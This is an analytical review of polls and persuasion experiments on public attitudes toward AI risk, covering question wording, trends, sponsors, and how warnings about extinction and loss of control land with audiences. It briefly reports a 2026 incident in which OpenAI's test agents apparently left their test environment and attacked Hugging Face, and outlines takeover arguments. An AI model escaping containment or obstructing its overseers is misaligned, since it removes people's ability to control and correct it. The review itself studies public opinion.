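"Worried" here means a rating of 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher, so only the lowest rating counted as not worried. Suppose that, of 100 people, 24 rate their worry about misinformation at 2, another 14 at 3, 8 at 4 and 6 at 5. Under Anthropic's rule, 52 of them would count as worried, but only 14 would if the cutoff were 4. The survey is so large that its margin of sampling error is only 0.6 points, but that margin doesn't reflect how much the result depends on the cutoff.

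Asking people to flag harms first probably lowered the figures, since someone with a mild concern could skip the item. The survey company Verasight left out that step in a smaller American poll, which it paid for itself. In September 2025, it asked 1,519 adults how concerned they were about "misinformation in AI output". According to Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), 86 percent were at least somewhat concerned, 58 percent were very or extremely concerned, and 33 percent were extremely concerned. Any of these figures could have been reported as the main result. The surveys were only a few months apart, so the gap between Verasight's 86 percent and Anthropic's 52 percent probably comes from differences in procedure and wording.

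Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about crime, surveillance or terrorism that involved AI. Anthropic's summary gives no exact figure for going rogue, but the share lies between 25 and 50 percent, because only three of the 20 harms worried a majority and every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents. When Civiqs let people describe the dangers in their own words, 8 percent mentioned AI becoming autonomous and 9 percent mentioned jobs. Civiqs counted each person only once, which lowers its figures, but much of the difference between the two surveys must come from showing people the harm on a list.

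In the UK, Diffusion.Au found that 51 percent of adults were "extremely" concerned about deepfakes and another 26 percent were "very" concerned. Respondents rated 14 risks and could choose "extremely" for every one. Even the lowest-ranked risks concerned a majority when the top three levels of concern are combined. Ratings like these show which risks bother people more, but they are weak evidence of how much any one risk matters to them.

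### How the choice of answers changes the result

Fewer people give a negative answer about AI when a poll offers a middle option. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent said more good than harm. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next 10 years, and respondents could answer that good and bad would be equal. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 39 percent expected a negative impact in June and July, 18 percent expected a positive one, and 35 percent chose the middle option. Presumably some of that 35 percent had weighed both sides, and others chose the middle option to avoid taking a position.

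Pollsters get closely matching results when they ask similar questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of the adults Pew surveyed in February expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years, 16 percent a positive one, and 31 percent an equal mix. Annenberg's figures from February and March were 42, 17 and 32 percent. So the totals are not arbitrary, though given Converse's finding, this could be true even if many individuals were guessing.

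Asking people which party they prefer on AI can create a preference that they barely have. When Fox News asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, they split 51 to 46 in favour of the Democrats (Fox News, *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). In September the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, let people answer that neither party could be trusted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent gave that answer, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Among people who picked a party, both polls found a similar slight lean towards the Democrats, about 52 percent in AP-NORC's and 53 percent in Fox's, but only AP-NORC's showed how many people had no favourite.

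Support for halting AI also depends on the alternatives offered. A Politico poll in September found that 48 percent of Americans thought AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In Anthropic's survey, where people could choose only three measures from a list, 27 percent chose slowing development for safety and 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm. Many people who support a pause in a yes-or-no question would apparently accept a milder measure.

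Poll results differ most on whether AI is developing too quickly. In April, 44 percent of Americans told the polling firm Public First that it was, according to a Politico article copied in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share at 71 percent in May. A quarter of the country is very unlikely to have changed its mind in a month, so most of the 27-point gap must come from differences in the wording, the answer options or the samples.

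Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are given. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports how 2,519 American adults responded to a series of claims about AI in October 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison supported the work with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute. About 59 percent agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 66 percent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. At least 25 percent must have agreed with both (59 + 66 − 100). These answers are consistent, since a technology could do both, but the overlap means that the 59 percent can't simply be counted as opponents of AI, or the 66 percent as enthusiasts.

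The same survey found that 64 percent expected AI to "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". This is one of the few poll questions that comes close to the fear of no longer knowing what is real. Respondents had first read a description of AI which mentioned that it can work "without human supervision" and replace people at many tasks, so the subject was already on their minds. About 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 37 percent on whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, which suggests that many people had no ready answer to the more abstract question.

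The "not sure" answers in Annenberg's survey show a similar pattern. Only 7 percent of respondents were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and 9 percent were unsure how it would affect the accuracy of online news, which 51 percent expected it to harm. But 26 percent were unsure how AI would affect household utility bills, 30 percent how it would affect competition with China, and 33 percent whether Washington or the states should take the lead in regulating it. People seem to have a general view of where AI is heading but far fewer views about policy.

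### Fear without priority

People who fully believe a catastrophe is coming should rank it near the top of their concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, tested this with a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine *The Argument*, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of those polled, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. 25 percent thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top-two issue.

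By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it as a top issue. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction (2 of 27) ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 of 73). Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were at most slightly more likely than others to rank it as a top issue.

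The most natural reading is that many people who call extinction likely hold the belief loosely and might answer differently a week later. A few of these voters, though, may have been thinking of the distant future or may doubt that any politician could help, and others probably take "issue" to mean something that candidates argue about.

Other polls agree that AI ranks low. In July 2026 the news site Puck asked American voters which issue facing the country was most important. Two percent chose AI, and 4 percent put it first or second, the same share as taxes and half the share for crime (Puck, 2026). In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and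 unemployment. Half the UK public was extremely concerned about deepfakes, but Diffusion.Au acknowledges that AI "does not register as a standalone priority" there.

One survey found the opposite. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. That share depends heavily on how many concerns people could choose. If each person picks five from a list of 15, a third of people will pick the average concern. The time frame also matters, because people are more likely to name a technology they expect to grow when asked about the next five years, and prices and crime when asked about the country's problems now.

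Seismic and Diffusion.Au both argue that AI's low rankings understate public concern about it, because people encounter AI as part of other problems, such as jobs and health care. Futurion (2026), a Swedish survey report produced with Seismic, offers some support. Respondents named war and crime as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment. But someone who names unemployment as the biggest problem may be thinking about interest rates, and may agree that AI makes it worse only when a pollster suggests it. A ranking therefore can't show how much of the worry about jobs is worry about AI.

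### Changes since 2021

The longest American series comes from Pew, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these percentages:

| When Pew asked | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
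| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so the change came as most Americans were first hearing about chatbots. The group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. In the three years since, the figures have moved by no more than two points, although AI has improved enormously. The 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but the result was almost the same in 2022, so the change of wording probably doesn't explain the trend.

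Quinnipiac's results changed over a period when Pew's did not. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of people who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Both pollsters could be right. Pew asks about a feeling, and its scale can't record an increase in concern among people who were already more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac asks for a prediction and offers no middle option, so a slight change of mind can move someone from one answer to the other. People may also have started to notice AI in their own lives during that year.

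Stable totals can also hide large movements that cancel out. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose only from 62 to 67 percent between 2024 and 2026. Among Republicans the share fell from 70 to 61 percent, and among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Many of these people were probably giving their opinion of whoever was in charge in Washington, which they could do without thinking about AI.

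### Asking the same people twice

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the people from its February and March 2026 survey again in June and July, so it can check whether individuals changed their minds even where the totals stayed the same. Their views of AI's impact on the country hardly changed overall. The share who expected it to be negative went from 42 to 39 percent, well within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, which could also be chance.

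Individual answers were fairly consistent too. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer didn't help predict the second and 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If each answer is a lasting attitude plus random noise, lasting attitudes account for about 64 percent of the differences between people. People were about as consistent in their reports of how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact and habit, with a correlation of 0.66.

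That is much better than guessing, though it probably slightly overstates how firm the public's opinions are. The calculation includes only 1,089 people, presumably because the other 152 were unsure at least once, and those 152 are likely to have the weakest opinions. Four months is also a short time. People with firm opinions should keep them through a change of president, a spell of unemployment or a good experience with a chatbot, and no survey has yet followed the same Americans through enough of these events to show whether they do.

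Opinion did move on one question. Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and by about the same amount among people who answered both times. All of the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31 to 44 percent. Data centres are a concrete, local issue, and many communities had begun to argue about one. The speed of the change suggests that people were still forming their views, but those views may be harder to shift now that more people hold them strongly.

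### The incidents of 2026

Annenberg's interviews ended on July 19 and Pew's in June, before the public knew how serious the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents was. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Several polls followed within weeks. In Kasperson's theory, a resignation on grounds of conscience is a strong signal that nobody is in control, so the theory would predict a public reaction.

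The most alarming result came from Politico's poll of just over 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent were "almost certain" of it, and 22 percent saw very little or no risk. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented the result as following the industry's warnings. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went beyond the result, since Politico asked how likely people thought a disaster was, not how they felt about it. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so one person might use it for a 5 percent chance and another for a 40 percent chance.

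The poll can't show that the warnings frightened anyone, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. In June, 27 percent of people in Jain's poll called extinction "likely", but that isn't a baseline, because a person could see a moderate chance of extinction without thinking it likely. Concern of this kind was also common long before. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that about 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that the figure was holding steady.

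Where earlier results exist, opinion appears not to have moved. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected more harm than good from AI; at the end of September, 53 percent did. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew had found 63 percent in February. The two questions differ because Pew offered "not sure", which 16 percent chose, so comparing them rules out a huge change but not a moderate one.

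A small effect would also be hard to detect. If Quinnipiac had interviewed 1,500 people each time, the difference between its two polls would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, even before allowing for weighting. The question is also about day-to-day life, which an escaped AI agent in a data centre does not obviously affect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the release gives no earlier figure for comparison. Even in that poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

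The incidents may have changed how important AI is to people without changing how worried they are. The American polls that ranked AI against other issues date from June and July, so they can't show whether this happened. A repeat of Puck's question this winter would be more informative than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

Even a sharp rise in September would have been hard to attribute to any one cause. The midterm campaigns were under way, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become prominent in major races. A cleaner test compares people who happened to be interviewed just before an event with similar people interviewed just after it. Annenberg's summer survey had the right structure, with 652 people interviewed in late June and 668 in mid-July. But with groups that small, a difference would have to be at least about 7 points to stand out from chance.

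### Who paid for the polls

AI companies and campaigners both have reasons to care what these polls find. Anthropic sells AI and wants particular laws. Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, is a charity that wants the public "ready to mobilize", according to its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the British survey and use it to advise campaigners. Pew, Annenberg, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC are research organisations or universities with no product to sell, and the news outlets want newsworthy results.

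The sponsors' interests do not seem to have produced very different results. Diffusion.Au found that 65 percent of British adults thought AI was developing too fast, close to the figures from Pew and AP-NORC in the United States. Anthropic published the finding that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, which does little to help its business. Sponsors have more influence over which questions they ask and how their summaries open. Anthropic's summary opens with hopes of curing disease, and Diffusion.Au's opens with the claim that the public "has already made up its mind".

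Diffusion.Au calls support for regulation "a settled consensus", partly because other British surveys show it rising from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2024–25. But a rise of 10 points in about two years means that opinion was still changing. A single survey can't show that opinion has settled either, however lopsided its results.

### Questions with a cost

People can support almost any aim when a poll doesn't ask them to choose between aims. In an AP-NORC poll that didn't require a choice, about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Around half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. When a survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*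 asked people to choose, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is a weak test of how firm that support is, because 77 percent of the same respondents wanted development to slow down or stop anyway. Slower development would be a drawback only for the minority who wanted AI to keep its present pace or speed up.

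A better example comes from the UK, where Diffusion.Au gave people six choices between safety and some opportunity. On the four clearest, the cautious side won by between three to one and seven to one. But on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve its services, the two sides were only seven percentage points apart. More people were strongly against sharing (27 percent) than strongly in favour (11 percent). Many people were less cautious about AI when the alternative was better health care.

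In Anthropic's survey, 48 percent of Americans named curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, so a similar trade-off would test their support for slowing AI down. A pollster could ask half the respondents whether they favour a slowdown, and the other half whether they would favour one that delayed new treatments by five years, then put the same questions to the same people six months later. Those who accepted the delay both times would have an opinion that a government could rely on. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, but unless it asks the same people again, it will learn only whether the totals have changed.

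## Which descriptions of the risk persuade people

Most polls record what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Campaigners want to know what would change people's minds, and they disagree about whether to mention an AI takeover. Some think the subject draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Others take the danger seriously but doubt that most people will listen.

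### Whether takeover warnings distract from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it alongside critics who accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". People who think AI mainly gives some people power over others often make the same complaint. The complaint assumes that people can only worry about so much, so someone who starts to fear extinction will care less about biased hiring software.

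Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

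Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment used all three ratings. People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

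The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if all were false (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). They therefore also applied a stricter test, which the drop narrowly failed. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could also be due to chance. Weighted by sample size, the two results average to a drop of about 0.1 points, too small to give the complaint much support.

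The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also applies to institutions. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room there for a story about wrongly rejected benefit claims, and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Experiments on individuals can't show whether editors, funders and legislators neglect one danger when they take up another. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, on a questionnaire that reminded them of the present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of distant catastrophe does not "automatically" make people less alert to today's problems.

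### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would move Americans to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 adults about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

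Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people under 25. The three messages about children did about equally well, so wording seems to have mattered less for that theme.

Forcing people to choose between messages avoids a problem with ordinary ratings, where someone can be "extremely concerned" about everything. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so the ranking of these 18 messages is fairly precise. But the ranking only shows how the messages compare with each other. People had to pick a worst message each time they picked a best one, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Each theme's rank also depends on just three sentences. Mental health ranked low largely because of one message,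 in which a chatbot therapist made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have been about average.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist talk of extinction. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first reason doesn't fit the results well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did moderately well, and when focus groups discussed children, participants kept bringing up teenagers' suicides. The third reason fits better, since any parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

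The jobs messages were compelling but may not lead to much action. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey recorded which messages people found compelling, but not whether they signed anything afterwards.

Seismic believes everyday concerns are the best way to build public pressure on AI policy, so the ranking suits its strategy. But its researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

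### A call for human control

Results from the United Kingdom are more mixed. They come from a dial test in Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, which surveyed UK adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025. Participants heard recordings of five messages about AI policy in random order. As they listened, they moved a slider at least once every two seconds to show how persuasive they found each part, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. They also gave each message an overall rating after hearing it.

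The message about "runaway risks", which called for keeping AI under human control, scored lowest of the five while it was playing. Ten seconds in, it averaged 53.9, while the other four were between 61 and 63. It finished at 66.1, compared with 72.2 for a message proposing an independent regulator, and then dipped briefly to 49.7. But most groups rated it considerably higher after thinking about it. By then the lowest-rated message, at 67.1, was the one about innovation and growth, which had started with the highest score.

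How much a slow start matters depends on what the message is for, though Diffusion.Au considers it a serious weakness in political communication. Someone scrolling past a video decides within seconds whether to keep watching, so a weak opening loses them. The later rating is probably the better guide for people deciding how to vote or whether to write to an MP, because they have had time to think.

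A low score on the dial is also hard to interpret. Two groups fell below 50 when another message described global corporations replacing British workers with AI. Diffusion.Au took this to mean that listeners disliked the prospect and that the message was working as intended, but it treated low scores for runaway risks as a failure to engage people. Listeners may have disliked the prospect of runaway AI too, which would help explain why many of them called that message persuasive afterwards.

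British listeners responded well to a proposal for keeping AI under human control. The regulator message proposed an official body with legal powers to "test, audit, and switch off unsafe systems", and within 12 seconds of that passage every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points. In a separate comparison among the most populist groups, an argument for regulation based on "takeover" did slightly better than one based on wealth.

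Diffusion.Au argues that messages work when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. The most successful message, which scored 75.4, was about companies using artists' work without paying, and scores rose most sharply at the words "that's not progress; it's robbery". The explanation is plausible, but the five messages differed in subject as well as structure. To separate the effects of subject and structure, researchers would have to rewrite the runaway-risks message to name a company, describe something that had gone wrong and propose an off switch.

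In focus groups the following April, some people dismissed the idea of losing control of AI. One called it "scaremongering" and compared it to fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said "you can just turn it off". A third found it silly to think that people would become prisoners of AI. All three were in the same group, so they may have encouraged one another. They dismissed a takeover because they didn't believe it could happen, not because it seemed too distant or abstract to care about.

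### After a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to overcome that disbelief. Engagious, an American company, ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29. Participants used dials to rate a script in favour of AI safety rules. To make catastrophic risks believable, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

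Before the second round, held on August 13 and 20, more details became public about the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had left their test environment. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that possibilities people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed real to them.

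Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed in July because users didn't think it was true of themselves. It argued instead that AI is "dehumanizing", and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the rest more convincing. And because Engagious rewrote the script after seeing which arguments had failed, people would probably have responded better to it even without the incident.

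The summary does not give the number of participants or their scores. In small groups, large differences can be due to chance. For example, if 3 of 8 people in one group found takeover plausible and 6 of 8 in another did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. Engagious was also looking for a narrative that would build support for safety rules. It tested an opposing, optimistic script and concluded that the script's arguments were weak, but a company that sells AI might have written a better one.

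Still, an earlier experiment makes it more likely that the example mattered. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read short stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, and those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those that relied on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The incident in Engagious's script was vivid and true. Researchers could test which mattered more by giving two groups the same account and telling only one that it was true.

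An example can also persuade people of more than it proves. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case, so they may overestimate a rare harm after one memorable story. The incident is good evidence that a company can fail to contain its own systems, but much weaker evidence of how likely a takeover is. Someone who first hears about it in a focus group may not make that distinction.

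### Why these results may not conflict

The Seismic and British tests took place before the July incident, and the Engagious groups partly after it. In late 2025, campaigners who wanted to show that AI could escape human control had to rely mainly on laboratory tests, forecasts and experts' opinions. A message that people found far-fetched then might persuade more of them now, but nobody appears to have repeated the Seismic or British test.

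The messages also took different forms. Participants in the Seismic test saw a single short statement about existential risk next to three competing ones. Engagious's script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, and raised catastrophe only after describing the incident, so listeners had already heard several points they probably agreed with before the claim that was hardest to accept. On this evidence, extinction may be a poor way to open an argument but still worth raising later.

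Finally, the researchers measured different things. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred, Diffusion.Au measured how persuasive a message seemed, and Engagious looked at whether people found a danger plausible. Someone could leave the August groups believing that a takeover is possible and still choose the message about jobs. Similarly, in Jain's national poll, most American voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction did not rank it among their top issues.

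None of these three tests had a message mainly about deepfakes or misinformation. The omission is surprising in the British test, because deepfakes were among the risks that most worried people in the same survey. The evidence on which messages persuade people is therefore almost entirely about control, jobs and children. There is little evidence on whether people would respond to a warning about losing shared information.

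### Describing AI as a data process

Some communicators want to reduce fear of takeover. The FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on language, recommends defining AI as "a computer program used to find patterns in large amounts of data" and then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). The institute wants people to see AI as something that humans design and can change, and to pay more attention to how biased data can harm poor and minority communities.

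In the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. They began to talk about AI as a technology that people could control. The institute acknowledges that people may then mistakenly conclude that a machine without human failings must be objective and free of errors. It therefore advises also explaining how people are involved and how data can be biased.

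The evidence for this reassurance is more limited than the size of the project suggests. According to the methods supplement from the FrameWorks Institute, 7,867 American adults took part in its survey experiments, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023. The first experiment, with 1,557 people, tested the definition with and without the statement about awareness. Researchers asked participants whether AI can develop a consciousness or function without people, but not whether it could take over. The finding about takeover comes from short interviews and from focus groups held with 36 participants in August 2023. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21 percent said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI.

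The dates also matter, because the first survey began before the release of ChatGPT and the last ended before most Americans had used anything like it. "Finding patterns in data" was a reasonable description of AI for people who knew it mainly through film recommendations and spam filters. It leaves out most of what AI agents do, such as writing and running software, sending messages and working for hours without supervision. People who have watched an agent do these things may not find the definition reassuring.

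The bigger problem with the recommended definition is that someone could accept all of it and still have good reason to worry, because a machine's lack of awareness does not make it controllable. A chess program has no experience of the game and still beats every human player. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that nobody thinks was conscious. It spread much faster than he had expected and disrupted thousands of computers. The main arguments that AI could take over describe a system that is capable, pursues some result and obstructs people who try to stop it, whether or not it is conscious.

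The FrameWorks Institute treats existential fears as the product of a misconception, which is true for some people. Those who fear AI because they imagine it growing to resent humanity are probably worried for a bad reason. But telling them that AI has no feelings removes that reason without addressing the better ones. Campaigners could get much of the same benefit by explaining that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. In the survey experiments, this explanation made participants less likely to think that AI doesn't need humans. Campaigners can give it without implying that these people are always in control.

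The strategy also assumes that people must put existential fears aside before they can think about bias. Hoes and Gilardi found little support for this distraction argument. Their participants who read about extinction remained just as worried about present harms, so people may not need to set those fears aside first.

### Human-like language

Many critics blame takeover fears partly on everyday language, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change what people believe. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half read a version with human-like language. The others read the same content with that language removed,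 so that "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the results include the 718 who passed a reading test.

The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of their 13 measures. These included fear of losing control of AI, measured for example by whether people agreed that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. The result on control was inconclusive for the language model articles alone, and language models are the systems people are most likely to imagine taking over.

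This result is compatible with the reassurance seen in the focus groups, because those participants heard an explicit statement that AI isn't conscious, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the verbs and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The experiment also measured only one reading session, and most people have heard AI described in human terms for years. Still, it suggests that avoiding "thinks" in an article is unlikely to change how readers feel about AI takeover.

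### Longer arguments for extinction

Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about catastrophic risks from AI and analysed responses from 97 of them. After reading the articles, participants were much less positive about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the articles changed this view as if they didn't. Participants were also less confident that testing can make AI safe, though the evidence for this change was weaker, at 37 to 1. It was unclear whether the articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI.

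Only the answers about AI's effect on society can be compared directly before and after reading, because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, the second questionnaire used different questions from the first, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the second set made pessimistic answers easier to give, confidence in testing would appear to fall even if the articles had no effect. The second set could also hide a real change in fears about control if its questions were harder to agree with.

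People who hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction in person may also change their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

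Participants twice estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median moves a whole range at a time. Sixty-one percent gave the same answer both times, 29 people raised their estimate, and 6 lowered it.

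The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 points on average. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares conclude that a public event can change views, especially among people who are new to the topic.

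The event had no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. The audience was unusually worried before the event, when 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters asked the same question in 2023. A sceptical audience might have reacted quite differently.

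It is also unclear how long this effect lasts. People who knew the arguments well did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than people who hardly knew them. Their estimates should have been higher if hearing the arguments had a permanent effect. The effect may fade, or people who read more about the subject may also find good replies to the arguments. The newcomers who chose to attend may also have been unusually worried already. Surveying the same people six months later would have helped to decide between these explanations.

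### Fear and hope

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested different tones for describing catastrophic risks from AI. The 1,200 American participants each read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with the dangers and then turned to the efforts.

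The frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of people who had read nothing. The mixed article had the next largest effect and the hopeful one the smallest. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most on average, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article gave readers more reason to think it would. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

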